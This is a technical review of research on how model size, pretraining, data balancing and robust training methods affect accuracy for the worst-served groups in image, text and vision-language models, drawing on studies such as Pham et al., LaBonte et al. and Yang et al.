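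*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion for random-feature regression with average-loss training. In its theoretical analysis, overparameterisation does not worsen performance on the minority group, even when nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two groups. In its classification simulations, larger models made fewer errors on the minority when the inputs affected the label in broadly the same way in both groups, but more errors when the effects were largely opposite.

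## Larger classifiers, with and without pretraining

In the widening experiment, making the model wider hurt its performance on the worst group when the training objective gave rare groups extra weight. Developers without group labels cannot reweight groups, so they usually train for average performance. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) compared models of different sizes trained this way. Larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models sometimes did much better. The study did not compare joint with separate training, or successive rounds of retraining with each other.

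### Four families of network

The researchers used three families of image network (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet) and the language model BERT. They varied depth (the number of layers) separately from width (the number of units in each layer). Some networks were pretrained on a large general dataset, and others started from random parameters. The researchers trained every network until it fitted nearly every training example.

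The four tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI and two from CelebA, recognising blond hair and recognising lipstick. In the lipstick task, earrings are the spurious attribute. The table shows how worst-group test error changed as the networks grew.

| Task | Pretrained networks | Networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Fell | No clear change |
| CelebA, blond hair | No clear change | No clear change |
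| CelebA, lipstick | No clear change | No clear change |
| MultiNLI | Fell | No clear change |

On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained ResNet18 (18 layers) with a ResNet152 (152 layers) lowered worst-group error by about 18%, which apparently means percentage points.

Size may have caused that improvement only indirectly, through pretraining. A larger network usually learns better features during pretraining, so the two networks differed in their starting features as well as their size. Size made no difference to networks trained from scratch, which had no pretrained features. Pretraining may also have suited Waterbirds better than CelebA, because ImageNet, the usual pretraining dataset for image networks, has categories for dozens of bird species but none for hair colour. Pham and colleagues left the role of pretraining to later work.

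Comparing absolute accuracy across studies is risky. For average-loss training, Pham and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 39.5% on Waterbirds and 58.4% on blond hair, while the 2019 group DRO study reports 60.0% and 41.1% with a similar procedure. These differences are about as large as the effect of model size, and they go in opposite directions on the two datasets.

Pham and colleagues also reran the widening experiment's set-ups with average-loss training. On Waterbirds and the blond-hair task, worst-group error fell slightly as the models grew, then levelled off at around 50%. This agrees with the 2020 study's average-loss results. Bombari and Mondelli note that the effect of model size is less well understood for average-loss training than for reweighting.

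Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models for developers without group labels, and group DRO for those who have them.

### Balancing the classes

A developer without group labels still has class labels, such as blond or not blond, and can balance the classes. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that class balancing changes how model size affects group robustness. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, and five sizes of BERT, with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters.

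With suitable class balancing, larger models generally did better on the worst group. The improvement was up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as the models grew.

The right way to balance the classes depends on whether the rare group is in the larger or smaller class. CelebA has 5.7 times as many people without blond hair as with it. Blond men, a rare group, are in the smaller class, so discarding examples from the larger class keeps all of them and increases their share of the data. On Waterbirds, the same procedure discards more than two-thirds of the landbirds, including many of the few that appear on water, so it can make that group even rarer.

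Drawing examples from the smaller class more often avoids discarding data. But with this method, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed over long training runs and ended up no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the repeated minority examples. Reweighting by group had a similar problem in the widening experiment.

They also retrained the kinds of ResNet that Pham and colleagues had used, this time with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, increasing network size now helped much more. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size, although larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did perform better on the same task.

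### A minority that follows a different rule

*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* offers a theory for the favourable results. The label is $\beta_0\cdot x$ plus noise for the minority and $\beta_1\cdot x$ plus noise for the majority. Both groups have the same distribution of inputs, so even a flexible model cannot learn a separate rule for each.

The model is a random-feature regression with $N$ features:

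$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta_j\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

Training chooses only the coefficients $a_j$. The $\theta_j$ are random and fixed, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear activation function. The number of coefficients $N$ can grow while the number of inputs $d$ stays the same. Once $N$ exceeds the number of examples $n$, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the theory uses the one with the smallest norm.

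As $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow in fixed proportions, the minority's expected squared error approaches

$$\lVert\beta_0\rVert^2\,\mathcal B+\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\mathcal M_1+(\beta_0\cdot\delta)\,\mathcal M_2+\tau^2\,\mathcal V,\qquad \delta=\beta_1-\beta_0$$

The $\mathcal B$ term is the error that would remain if everyone followed the minority's rule and there were no noise. The $\mathcal V$ term comes from label noise, which has variance $\tau^2$. The two middle terms arise because the majority follows a different rule, and they depend on the majority's share of the data.

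The researchers plotted this formula for models with more features than examples. For every majority share and every angle between the rules that they plotted, the minority's error fell or stayed level as $N$ grew. The researchers write in the abstract that overparameterisation "always improves" minority performance, but they base this on the plotted curves, because the formula is too complicated to show the trend directly.

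Even a very large model can predict poorly for the minority. Suppose the two rules are opposite vectors of length 1 and the majority makes up 80% of the data. With unlimited data, average-loss training would produce $0.8\beta_1+0.2\beta_0=-0.6\beta_0$. The minority's squared error would be 1.6² = 2.56, compared with 1 from always predicting zero.

Subsampling the majority to the size of the minority would bring the learned rule to zero, which would lower the minority's error from 2.56 to 1 and raise the majority's from 0.16 to 1. In the theory, subsampling helps the minority most when the rules differ strongly. When the rules are similar, subsampling the training data for a very large model can do slightly more harm than good, because the discarded examples contained useful information.

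The researchers had first tried ordinary linear regression, where a larger model can increase the minority's error. A linear model with more inputs than examples misses a fraction $1-n/d$ of the signal, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the number of inputs. If both groups follow the same rule and the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, the error is 6 times the noise variance with twice as many inputs as examples, and 7.8 times with four times as many. The researchers switched to random features partly because the linear result disagreed with experiments such as those of Pham and colleagues, so those experiments support the theory less than they would if it had predicted them independently.

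### When one group is easier to learn

Bell and Sagun studied disparities that do not come from rare groups or spurious attributes. Using groups of equal size, they compared a model trained jointly on all groups with models trained separately on each group. Their amplification factor is the joint model's accuracy gap between groups divided by the accuracy gap between the separate models.

The main tasks used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. In one task, the easy group was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group was medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network had to sort the images into two classes, one combining flowers with one of the hard categories and the other combining aquatic mammals with the remaining hard category. It eventually fitted all the training images in both groups, but its test accuracy remained lower on the hard group, and the gap was larger than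 training on each group separately would predict.

Across 30 such tasks, the amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. LeNet's low factor is not necessarily an advantage, since the simpler models had poor accuracy overall and may have performed badly on both groups. Widening ResNet-18 brought its factor down to almost 1, which fits the argument that flexible models have less of a trade-off between accuracy on one group and accuracy on another.

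The amplification factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early could make amplification worse. A penalty on large parameters had almost no effect, but a penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input brought the factor below 1.

Bell and Sagun also trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs in FairFace, with equal numbers and matching ages for each race label. Joint training widened most of the accuracy gaps between photographs labelled as Black and those of other groups, but narrowed the gaps measured against photographs labelled as white. Adding 60% more photographs labelled as Black reduced the disparity, and sampling the existing ones twice as often reduced it by a smaller amount.

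In another test, a classifier identified household objects in photographs from homes at four income levels. Joint training widened the gaps between the poorest quarter and the others. This result is harder to attribute to difficulty alone because the mix of objects also differed between income levels.

### A theory of joint and separate training

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* analyses the same comparison for linear regression. The groups can differ in size, in how their inputs vary, in the rule that produces their labels and in the amount of label noise. The model has $m$ parameters, which a random projection converts into weights on the $d$ inputs. If $R_s$ is the expected squared error on group $s$, $\hat f$ is the joint model and $\hat f_s$ is the model trained only on group $s$, the amplification factor is

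$$\frac{\big|R_2(\hat f)-R_1(\hat f)\big|}{\big|R_2(\hat f_2)-R_1(\hat f_1)\big|}$$

The main theorem expresses each error as the sum of a bias term and a variance term, and calculates both from six quantities that solve a system of equations. For equal groups and almost no penalty, the effect of adding parameters depends on how many inputs there are per example:

| Number of inputs | Effect of adding parameters |
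|---|---|
| Fewer than the examples | The joint gap shrinks and levels off |
| About equal to the examples | The joint gap and the amplification factor grow, then level off at a high value |
| More than the examples | The joint gap peaks when there are as many parameters as examples, then shrinks, but the factor stays above 1 |

The peak occurs because a model that can only just fit all its training examples is very sensitive to noise. With 400 examples in two equal groups, the joint model reaches this point at 400 parameters and the separate models at 200. If there are more than 200 inputs, the factor drops below 1 at 200 parameters. This happens because the separate models get worse, which widens the gap between them, and not because the joint model gets fairer.

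The paper also derives a simple formula for a special case. The groups are equal in size, there is no penalty, each group has more examples than inputs, and there are at least as many parameters as inputs. Group 1's variation is concentrated in a few directions, while group 2's is spread over more. Let $\varphi=d/n$, where $n$ is the total number of examples, and let $\sigma_s^2$ be the label noise in group $s$. A model trained separately on group $s$ has an error of

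$$R_s(\hat f_s)=\frac{2\varphi}{1-2\varphi}\,\sigma_s^2$$

In most directions, group 1's inputs barely vary compared with group 2's. The joint model learns those directions almost entirely from group 2, and mistakes there hardly affect group 1. The joint model's error is therefore close to zero on group 1 and the same as before on group 2. Dividing the joint gap by the separate gap gives

$$\frac{\sigma_2^2}{|\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2|}=\frac{c}{|c-1|},\qquad c=\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

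A high amplification factor is not evidence that joint training has harmed either group. For example, with 200 inputs, 1,000 examples and noise variances of 1 and 2, separate models have errors of 0.67 for group 1 and 1.33 for group 2, while the joint model has errors of 0 and 1.33. The factor is 2, even though joint training has helped group 1 and left group 2's error unchanged. If the noise levels are equal, the separate models have no gap and the factor is infinite.

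In simulations with 400 examples, the measured errors were close to the theory's predictions. The researchers also trained small convolutional networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit randomly coloured red or green. In the training data, 5% of red digits and 25% of green ones had wrong labels. Networks trained separately on each colour showed a clear performance gap between the colours, but a network trained on both did about equally well on each. Both colours followed the same rule, so the cleaner red examples helped the network with green digits. In Bell and Sagun's CIFAR-100 tasks, by contrast, learning to tell flowers from aquatic mammals gives little help with telling apart two kinds of land animal.

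When the researchers gave both colours the same noise level and widened one layer of the network, the joint gap shrank and then levelled off. This matches the theory's prediction for data with fewer inputs than examples.

When one group is much smaller than the other, a larger model does not always close the gap in error between them. In simulations where the minority made up 10% of the data, both groups followed the same rule, but some inputs varied only in the minority. The model therefore could not learn how to use those inputs from the majority's examples. In some of these simulations, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's however large the model became. The researchers connect this to the widening experiment, but the mechanism is different because the extra inputs help determine the minority's labels and so are not spurious attributes.

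### Why the results differ

The training objective explains the most obvious conflict between these findings, because larger models lost a benefit of reweighting that training on average loss had never provided. Pretraining explains some of the improvements seen in larger models, since Pham and colleagues found no improvement with size in networks trained from scratch.

Results also depend on how the groups differ. If the groups share a rule, one group's data can help the model predict the other, but if their rules are opposite, a single model has to compromise. When the rules were largely opposite, larger random-feature models had lower squared error on the minority in regression but made more mistakes on it in classification. Larger classifiers may make more of these mistakes because they learn the majority's rule more accurately and so get the minority wrong more consistently, whereas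 small, noisy ones are sometimes right by accident.

Some differences between datasets and architectures remain unexplained. With balanced classes, larger models kept improving on Waterbirds and CelebA after they could fit every training example, but got slightly worse on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the datasets may differ in how informative the spurious attributes are relative to the core features, but they have not tested this. It is also unclear why larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks improved on CelebA when larger ResNets did not.

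The experimental results also differ from the linear theory on regularisation. In the theory, overparameterised models amplify disparities more as the penalty weakens or training continues. In Bell and Sagun's experiments, the usual penalty made almost no difference, and amplification was greatest early in training.

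## A comparison of 194 vision-language models

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did better on the worst group only if they were pretrained, and only on some tasks. Many developers now use a pretrained model without training it for their own task. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 publicly available models used in this way, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Larger models were better at recognising everyday objects, but size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy when two attributes were misleading at once. The study tests whether size amplifies disparities, but it does not test retraining on a changing user base or compare joint with separate training.

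### Classifying images without task-specific training

A vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP contains two networks. An image encoder $\phi_I$ turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder $\phi_T$ does the same for a piece of text. Pretraining on captioned images from the web adjusts both networks so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors. To classify a new image $x$, the developer writes a description $t_c$ of each class $c$ and picks the class whose description is the closest match:

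$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a photograph scores 0.27 against "a photo of a pickup car" and 0.25 against "a photo of a sedan car", the model predicts "pickup". This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the task.

Spurious attributes can still affect the answer. If most web photographs of pickups show farm tracks, a city street behind the same pickup might lower its first score to 0.24, and the model would answer "sedan". Developers have no later training step in which to correct this with reweighting or group DRO.

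### Cars with two misleading cues

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickups and vans. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the second object (such as a stop sign or a cow) are also each urban or country, which makes eight groups.

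The background matches the car in 95% of the training images. The object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the background, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000. The test set has equal numbers of images from all eight groups.

A network trained on these images to minimize average loss relies heavily on both cues. In the published version of *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), such a network was 97.6% accurate on the training mix of groups. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. One method of correcting for spurious attributes reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but increased the object drop to 13.3. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the same kind of network was 20.0% accurate on its worst group.

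Zero-shot models do not use the training set, so any misleading associations they rely on were learned from the web. The best of the 194 had a worst-group accuracy of 86.4%.

The descriptions may also cause some mistakes. Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country", which could refer to the scenery, and used "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. But the country cars in UrbanCars also include minivans, which none of these words describes well. A model could therefore do badly on a group of country cars partly because of the wording.

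### Correlations across all the models

Sarridis and colleagues also tested the models on ImageNet, where they had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and on CelebA's blond-hair task, where sex is the only spurious attribute. They summarised the results with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

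| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

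The correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when the researchers used 80 different phrasings of the descriptions. That is still weak, but unlikely to be chance in a sample of 194 models.

Sarridis and colleagues also grouped UrbanCars images by which cues were misleading. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when neither cue was misleading, 0.49 when only the background was, 0.25 when only the object was, and 0.16 when both were. They suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps only if the context is right. However, even the last correlation is positive, so larger models did not generally do worse on the hardest images.

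### Comparisons that change only model size

Larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as having newer training data. To separate these effects, the researchers found 11 sets of models that differed in network size but had the same model family, training data, image resolution and patch size. (These models cut an image into square patches before processing it.) Comparing every pair within each set gave 26 comparisons:

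| Measure | Mean change with size | Increases | Decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

One UrbanCars comparison was a tie.

On CelebA, the correlation across all models is clearly positive, but the matched comparisons show a slight decrease. Both can be true. Suppose two older models with 100 and 200 million parameters score 70% and 69%, while two newer models with better data and 400 and 800 million parameters score 85% and 84%. The rank correlation between size and accuracy is 0.6, although the larger model in each matched pair is less accurate.

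The matched sets also cover a narrower range of CelebA scores, from 78.9% to 87.6%. The full collection includes much weaker models, such as a group that averaged 44.4% after training on only 13 million images. The overall correlation may come largely from the difference between weak and strong models, and it provides little evidence about whether enlarging an already good model helps.

On UrbanCars, the mean change of −4.2 points is weak evidence that increasing model size hurts performance. The changes across the 26 comparisons range from −48 to +35 points, with a standard deviation of about 24. The standard error of the mean would be almost 5 points even if the comparisons were independent, which they are not, because one unusual model affects several of them. For example, one set of CLIP models scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% in order of size, and the 48.8% score is used in three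 of the set's six comparisons.

The groups in the test set are also small. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the test set has 1,000 images, which makes 125 per group. An accuracy near 50% on a group of that size has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points.

Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set gives a mean of −10.8 points instead of −4.2. Most of the 4.2-point decrease comes from models trained on WebLI, a Google collection of 10 billion images with text. The nine comparisons between WebLI models average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5.

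In all five WebLI sets, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 48 points from the "base" size to the "large" one. This consistency suggests a real problem with those large models, but not a general effect of size. In the two sets that include an even larger model, accuracy partly recovered, from 34.4% to 50.4% in one and from 38.4% to 73.6% in the other.

### Training-data size and curation

Of the factors the researchers examined, the size of the training data had the strongest correlation with UrbanCars worst-group accuracy. Among models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered collection of web images, average worst-group accuracy was 21.2% with 13 million images, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with 1 billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Although the models differ across dataset sizes, these averages suggest that the benefit levels off.

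The table compares CLIP models of the same network size more closely, by their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The number at the end of each dataset's name is the number of training images.

| Training data | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% |
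| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% |

Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M added 14 points for models with large patches but less than one point for those with small patches. Results also varied with the source of the data. Across three collections of 400 million images, they differed by up to 20 points with small patches and up to 25 with large ones.

Sarridis and colleagues also report that curation, or selecting training examples for quality, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. They attribute the difference to "curation alone", but the comparison does not hold other factors fixed. DFNDR-2B comes from the MobileCLIP2 project, which has its own training method, while the CommonCrawl models belong to the CLIP family.

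The CommonCrawl data may be curated too. Hugging Face's *metaclip-h14-fullcc2.5b* page describes a model from Meta's MetaCLIP project trained on 2.5 billion CommonCrawl examples, and MetaCLIP is a curation method. If the study's CommonCrawl models come from that project, the 25-point difference is between two curated datasets.

CommonPool and DataComp make a better comparison, because DataComp is a filtered version of CommonPool. At the billion-image scale, models trained on either one averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on DataComp averaged 81.1%, and those trained on CommonPool averaged 52.7%. Filtering therefore had no apparent benefit on UrbanCars, where two cues are misleading, though these averages also mix different networks.

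We cannot expect more data to remove a spurious attribute that is common on the web. Li and colleagues found that many photographs of cartons in both ImageNet and the LAION datasets have a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to test images, a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M became 12 points more accurate at recognising cartons. A larger model trained on LAION-2B gained 16 points, so it relied on the watermark at least as much.

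In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually build such tests around the mistakes of models trained on ImageNet. The tests may therefore miss spurious attributes that CLIP models learned from other data.

### Worst-group accuracy and gaps in generative models

A generative vision-language model writes answers to questions about an image. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested several families of these models with questions such as whether the person in a photograph has wavy hair. Each of their five datasets has two groups, such as men and women. The table lists the models in order of size and shows averages over the datasets.

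| Family | Parameters (billions) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7, 13, 34 | 66.1, 66.6, 66.9 | 3.9, 5.7, 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7, 32, 72 | 75.7, 68.2, 76.3 | 2.9, 7.7, 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 61.6, 72.6, 74.4 | 10.5, 2.1, 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 11, 90 | 69.3, 70.5 | 10.1, 11.1 |

The largest model in every family had a higher worst-group accuracy than the smallest, but in three of the four families it also had a wider accuracy gap between the groups. Whether size helped therefore depends on the measure. With LLaVA, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 74.2% on the better-served group but by less than one point on the other, so the gap nearly doubled.

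The LLaVA result comes mainly from two datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, which account for 6.4 of the largest model's 7.3 points. On CelebA, that model was right only 44.8% of the time, worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Model family sometimes mattered more than size. The smallest Qwen model had a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap than any LLaVA model.

Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, measured a gap between text and pictures rather than between groups of people. They showed 23 models pictures of two people and asked questions that the pictures could not answer, such as whether the man or the woman was the secretary, so the right answer was always "unknown". The gap is how far the share of "unknown" answers falls when a scenario is shown as a picture instead of described in text.

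This gap shrank steadily as the models grew in the Qwen2.5-VL family, from 34.5 points at 3 billion parameters to 9.8 at 72 billion. The InternVL3.5 family showed no trend, and the largest model had the widest gap, at 52.5 points. Here too, a gap can widen while results improve. When Qwen3-VL grew from 4 to 8 billion parameters, the share of "unknown" answers to pictures rose from 46.7% to 58.1%, but the share for text rose more, so the gap increased from 15.8 to 25.0 points.

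### Results for text alone

In the text version of the same test, larger models usually gave the right answer more often. Qwen3-VL answered "unknown" 37.0% of the time with 2 billion parameters and 91.6% with 32 billion. But a model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score, so part of the improvement could come from greater caution.

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, asked language models which kinds of group a biased text targeted, such as groups defined by religion, disability or age. The largest difference in miss rates between kinds of group fell from 60.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 43.3 for the version with 70 billion.

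The results were different for texts that targeted people by both gender and sexual orientation. With the increase in size, the largest difference in miss rates between these texts and those with only one of the two targets widened from 54.8 to 73.6 percentage points. When the prompt included ten relevant examples, the same increase narrowed the difference from 27.7 to 16.4 points.

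## Twenty training methods on twelve datasets

Group DRO is one of many methods for helping the worst-served group, and some of the others are much simpler. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. The main comparison used the same kind of network for every method on a given dataset, so it tests whether robust training helps, but not whether disparities grow with model size, repeated retraining or joint training.

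### Balancing classes or groups

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data across classes or groups, either by drawing examples from the smaller ones more often (resampling) or by giving their losses more weight (reweighting). Balancing classes needs no group labels, but it may do little for a rare group. In the Waterbirds dataset, about 1,100 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds, and only 56 of those show them on land. Those 56 images carry 1.2% of the weight in average-loss training. Balancing the classes raises their share to about 2.5%, while balancing the groups raises it to 25%.

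Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2022 that simple balancing can compete with more complicated methods. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) lists published results that partly support this. Reweighting by class gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 82.9% on CelebA, almost as high as the 87.6% and 84.3% for reweighting by group. But on MultiNLI, both kinds of reweighting stayed below 70%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

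### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method by Liu and colleagues, uses a model's mistakes to find neglected examples:

1. Train a model with average loss, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Give those examples extra weight, such as ten times the normal amount.
4. Train a second model on the reweighted data.

The first model must make some errors on the training set, because a network that fits every training example leaves the list of misclassified examples empty. If the first model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 examples, a weight of 10 gives those 100 53% of the total weight. The list can also include mislabelled examples, which cause similar problems for DRO without group labels.

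JTT needs no group labels for training, but its success depends on how long the first model trains and how much extra weight its errors get. When Yang and colleagues chose these settings using group labels in the validation data, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 66.0%, although it varied by about 12 points between runs. When they used only class labels, it was 48.3%, below the 57.6% for average-loss training.

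### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that a network trained on average loss can learn the core features even when its predictions rely on a spurious attribute. In that case, much of the problem is in the last layer's weights. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), freezes the features and refits only the last layer on a small balanced dataset, usually taken from the validation data.

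For example, suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to 1 for "water" and −1 for "land". If the last layer gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 3, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. In balanced data the background doesn't help predict the label, so refitting the last layer on such data might change the weights to 3 for the bird and 0.2 for the background. The same bird then scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the network classifies it correctly as a waterbird.

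Classifier retraining (CRT), an older method, also refits only the last layer but uses class-balanced training data.

### Four kinds of shift

Rare groups can cause problems for different reasons. Yang and colleagues separate these reasons by dividing an input $x$ into core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and other attributes $a$, and applying Bayes' theorem:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

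The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which the researchers assume is the same in training and in use. The second is the evidence from the attributes, and the third is how common the class is. Either of the last two can mislead a model if the training data is unrepresentative, which gives four basic kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a class in training but not in use. In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all training images have a water background. Ignoring the core features for simplicity, the second factor is 0.95/0.26, or about 3.7, so the background strongly favours "waterbird". In balanced data the factor would be 1.
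- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some classes are much rarer than others, so the model is too reluctant to predict them.
- **Unseen attributes:** some attribute values are missing from training, at least for certain classes. For instance, a model may have to recognise objects against backgrounds that it has never seen.

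Real datasets often combine several of these, and Yang and colleagues sort each dataset by its dominant kind.

The sorting depends on how they measure each shift. They class MultiNLI as attribute imbalance because negation is only weakly associated with the label across the whole dataset. But only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation, which keeps the overall association low even if negation strongly predicts the label in those pairs. According to the dataset's published counts, the second sentence follows from the first in about a tenth of the pairs with a negation, compared with a third of all pairs.

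### Results with and without group labels

For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best and repeated it three times. In their main experiment, they had no group labels for training or validation. Methods that need group labels used class labels instead, so "group DRO" minimised the loss on the worst class. This experiment therefore does not test group DRO as its designers intended it to be used.

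The appendices also give results with group labels. For those, the researchers chose the settings that did best on the test set, so these results show each method's potential more than what a developer could expect. The table shows mean worst-group accuracy.

| Method | No group labels, 12 datasets | No group labels, 9 datasets | Group labels, 12 datasets | Group labels, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
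| Average loss | 59.9% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| CVaR DRO | 57.8% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| JTT | 60.1% | 61.2% | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Resampling | 64.3% | 67.0% | 69.8% | 73.8% |
| Reweighting | 63.6% | 65.6% | 70.8% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 66.6% | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| CRT | 66.1% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 73.5% |
| DFR | 66.2% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 72.0% |

The nine-dataset means leave out MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17 because their published summary results do not match the detailed ones. For example, worst-group accuracy on CXRMultisite with average-loss training is 50.1% in the summary but 0.0% in the detailed table. For Living17, the summary appears to list average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

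Without group labels, refitting the last layer worked best. DFR's narrow lead comes from Waterbirds, where it reached 89.0% and no other method exceeded 77.5%. DFR has an unusual advantage on this dataset because it refits on validation data, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. Over the other eight datasets, DFR averaged 67.3% and CRT 67.5%.

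CVaR DRO, which needs no group labels, did slightly worse than average-loss training. On MultiNLI its worst-group accuracy was 48.2%, 18 points below that of average-loss training. Protecting every possible minority of a certain size was therefore a poor substitute for knowing which groups mattered, at least with these networks.

Group labels helped the methods that could use them. On the nine datasets, group DRO gained 7.2 points and reweighting gained 9.2, while average-loss training gained 2.4 purely from better choices of settings. With labels, group DRO ranked fourth on both sets of datasets, but the leading methods were too close for their order to mean much.

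The results for individual datasets, again with group labels, differ more:

| Dataset | Average loss | Reweighting | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 86.9% | 78.6% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 82.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 72.5% | 70.6% | 69.6% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 50.2% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 71.7% |
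| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.9% | 71.6% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| ImageNetBG (new backgrounds) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| NICO++ (new combinations) | 37.6% | 41.9% | 37.8% | 23.7% |

Group DRO had the highest score of any method on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, which Yang and colleagues both classify as cases of attribute imbalance. This is possibly because its weights depend on each group's current loss instead of its size, so it can focus on a group that is hard but not especially small. In MIMIC-CXR, even the smallest group has 7,846 training images.

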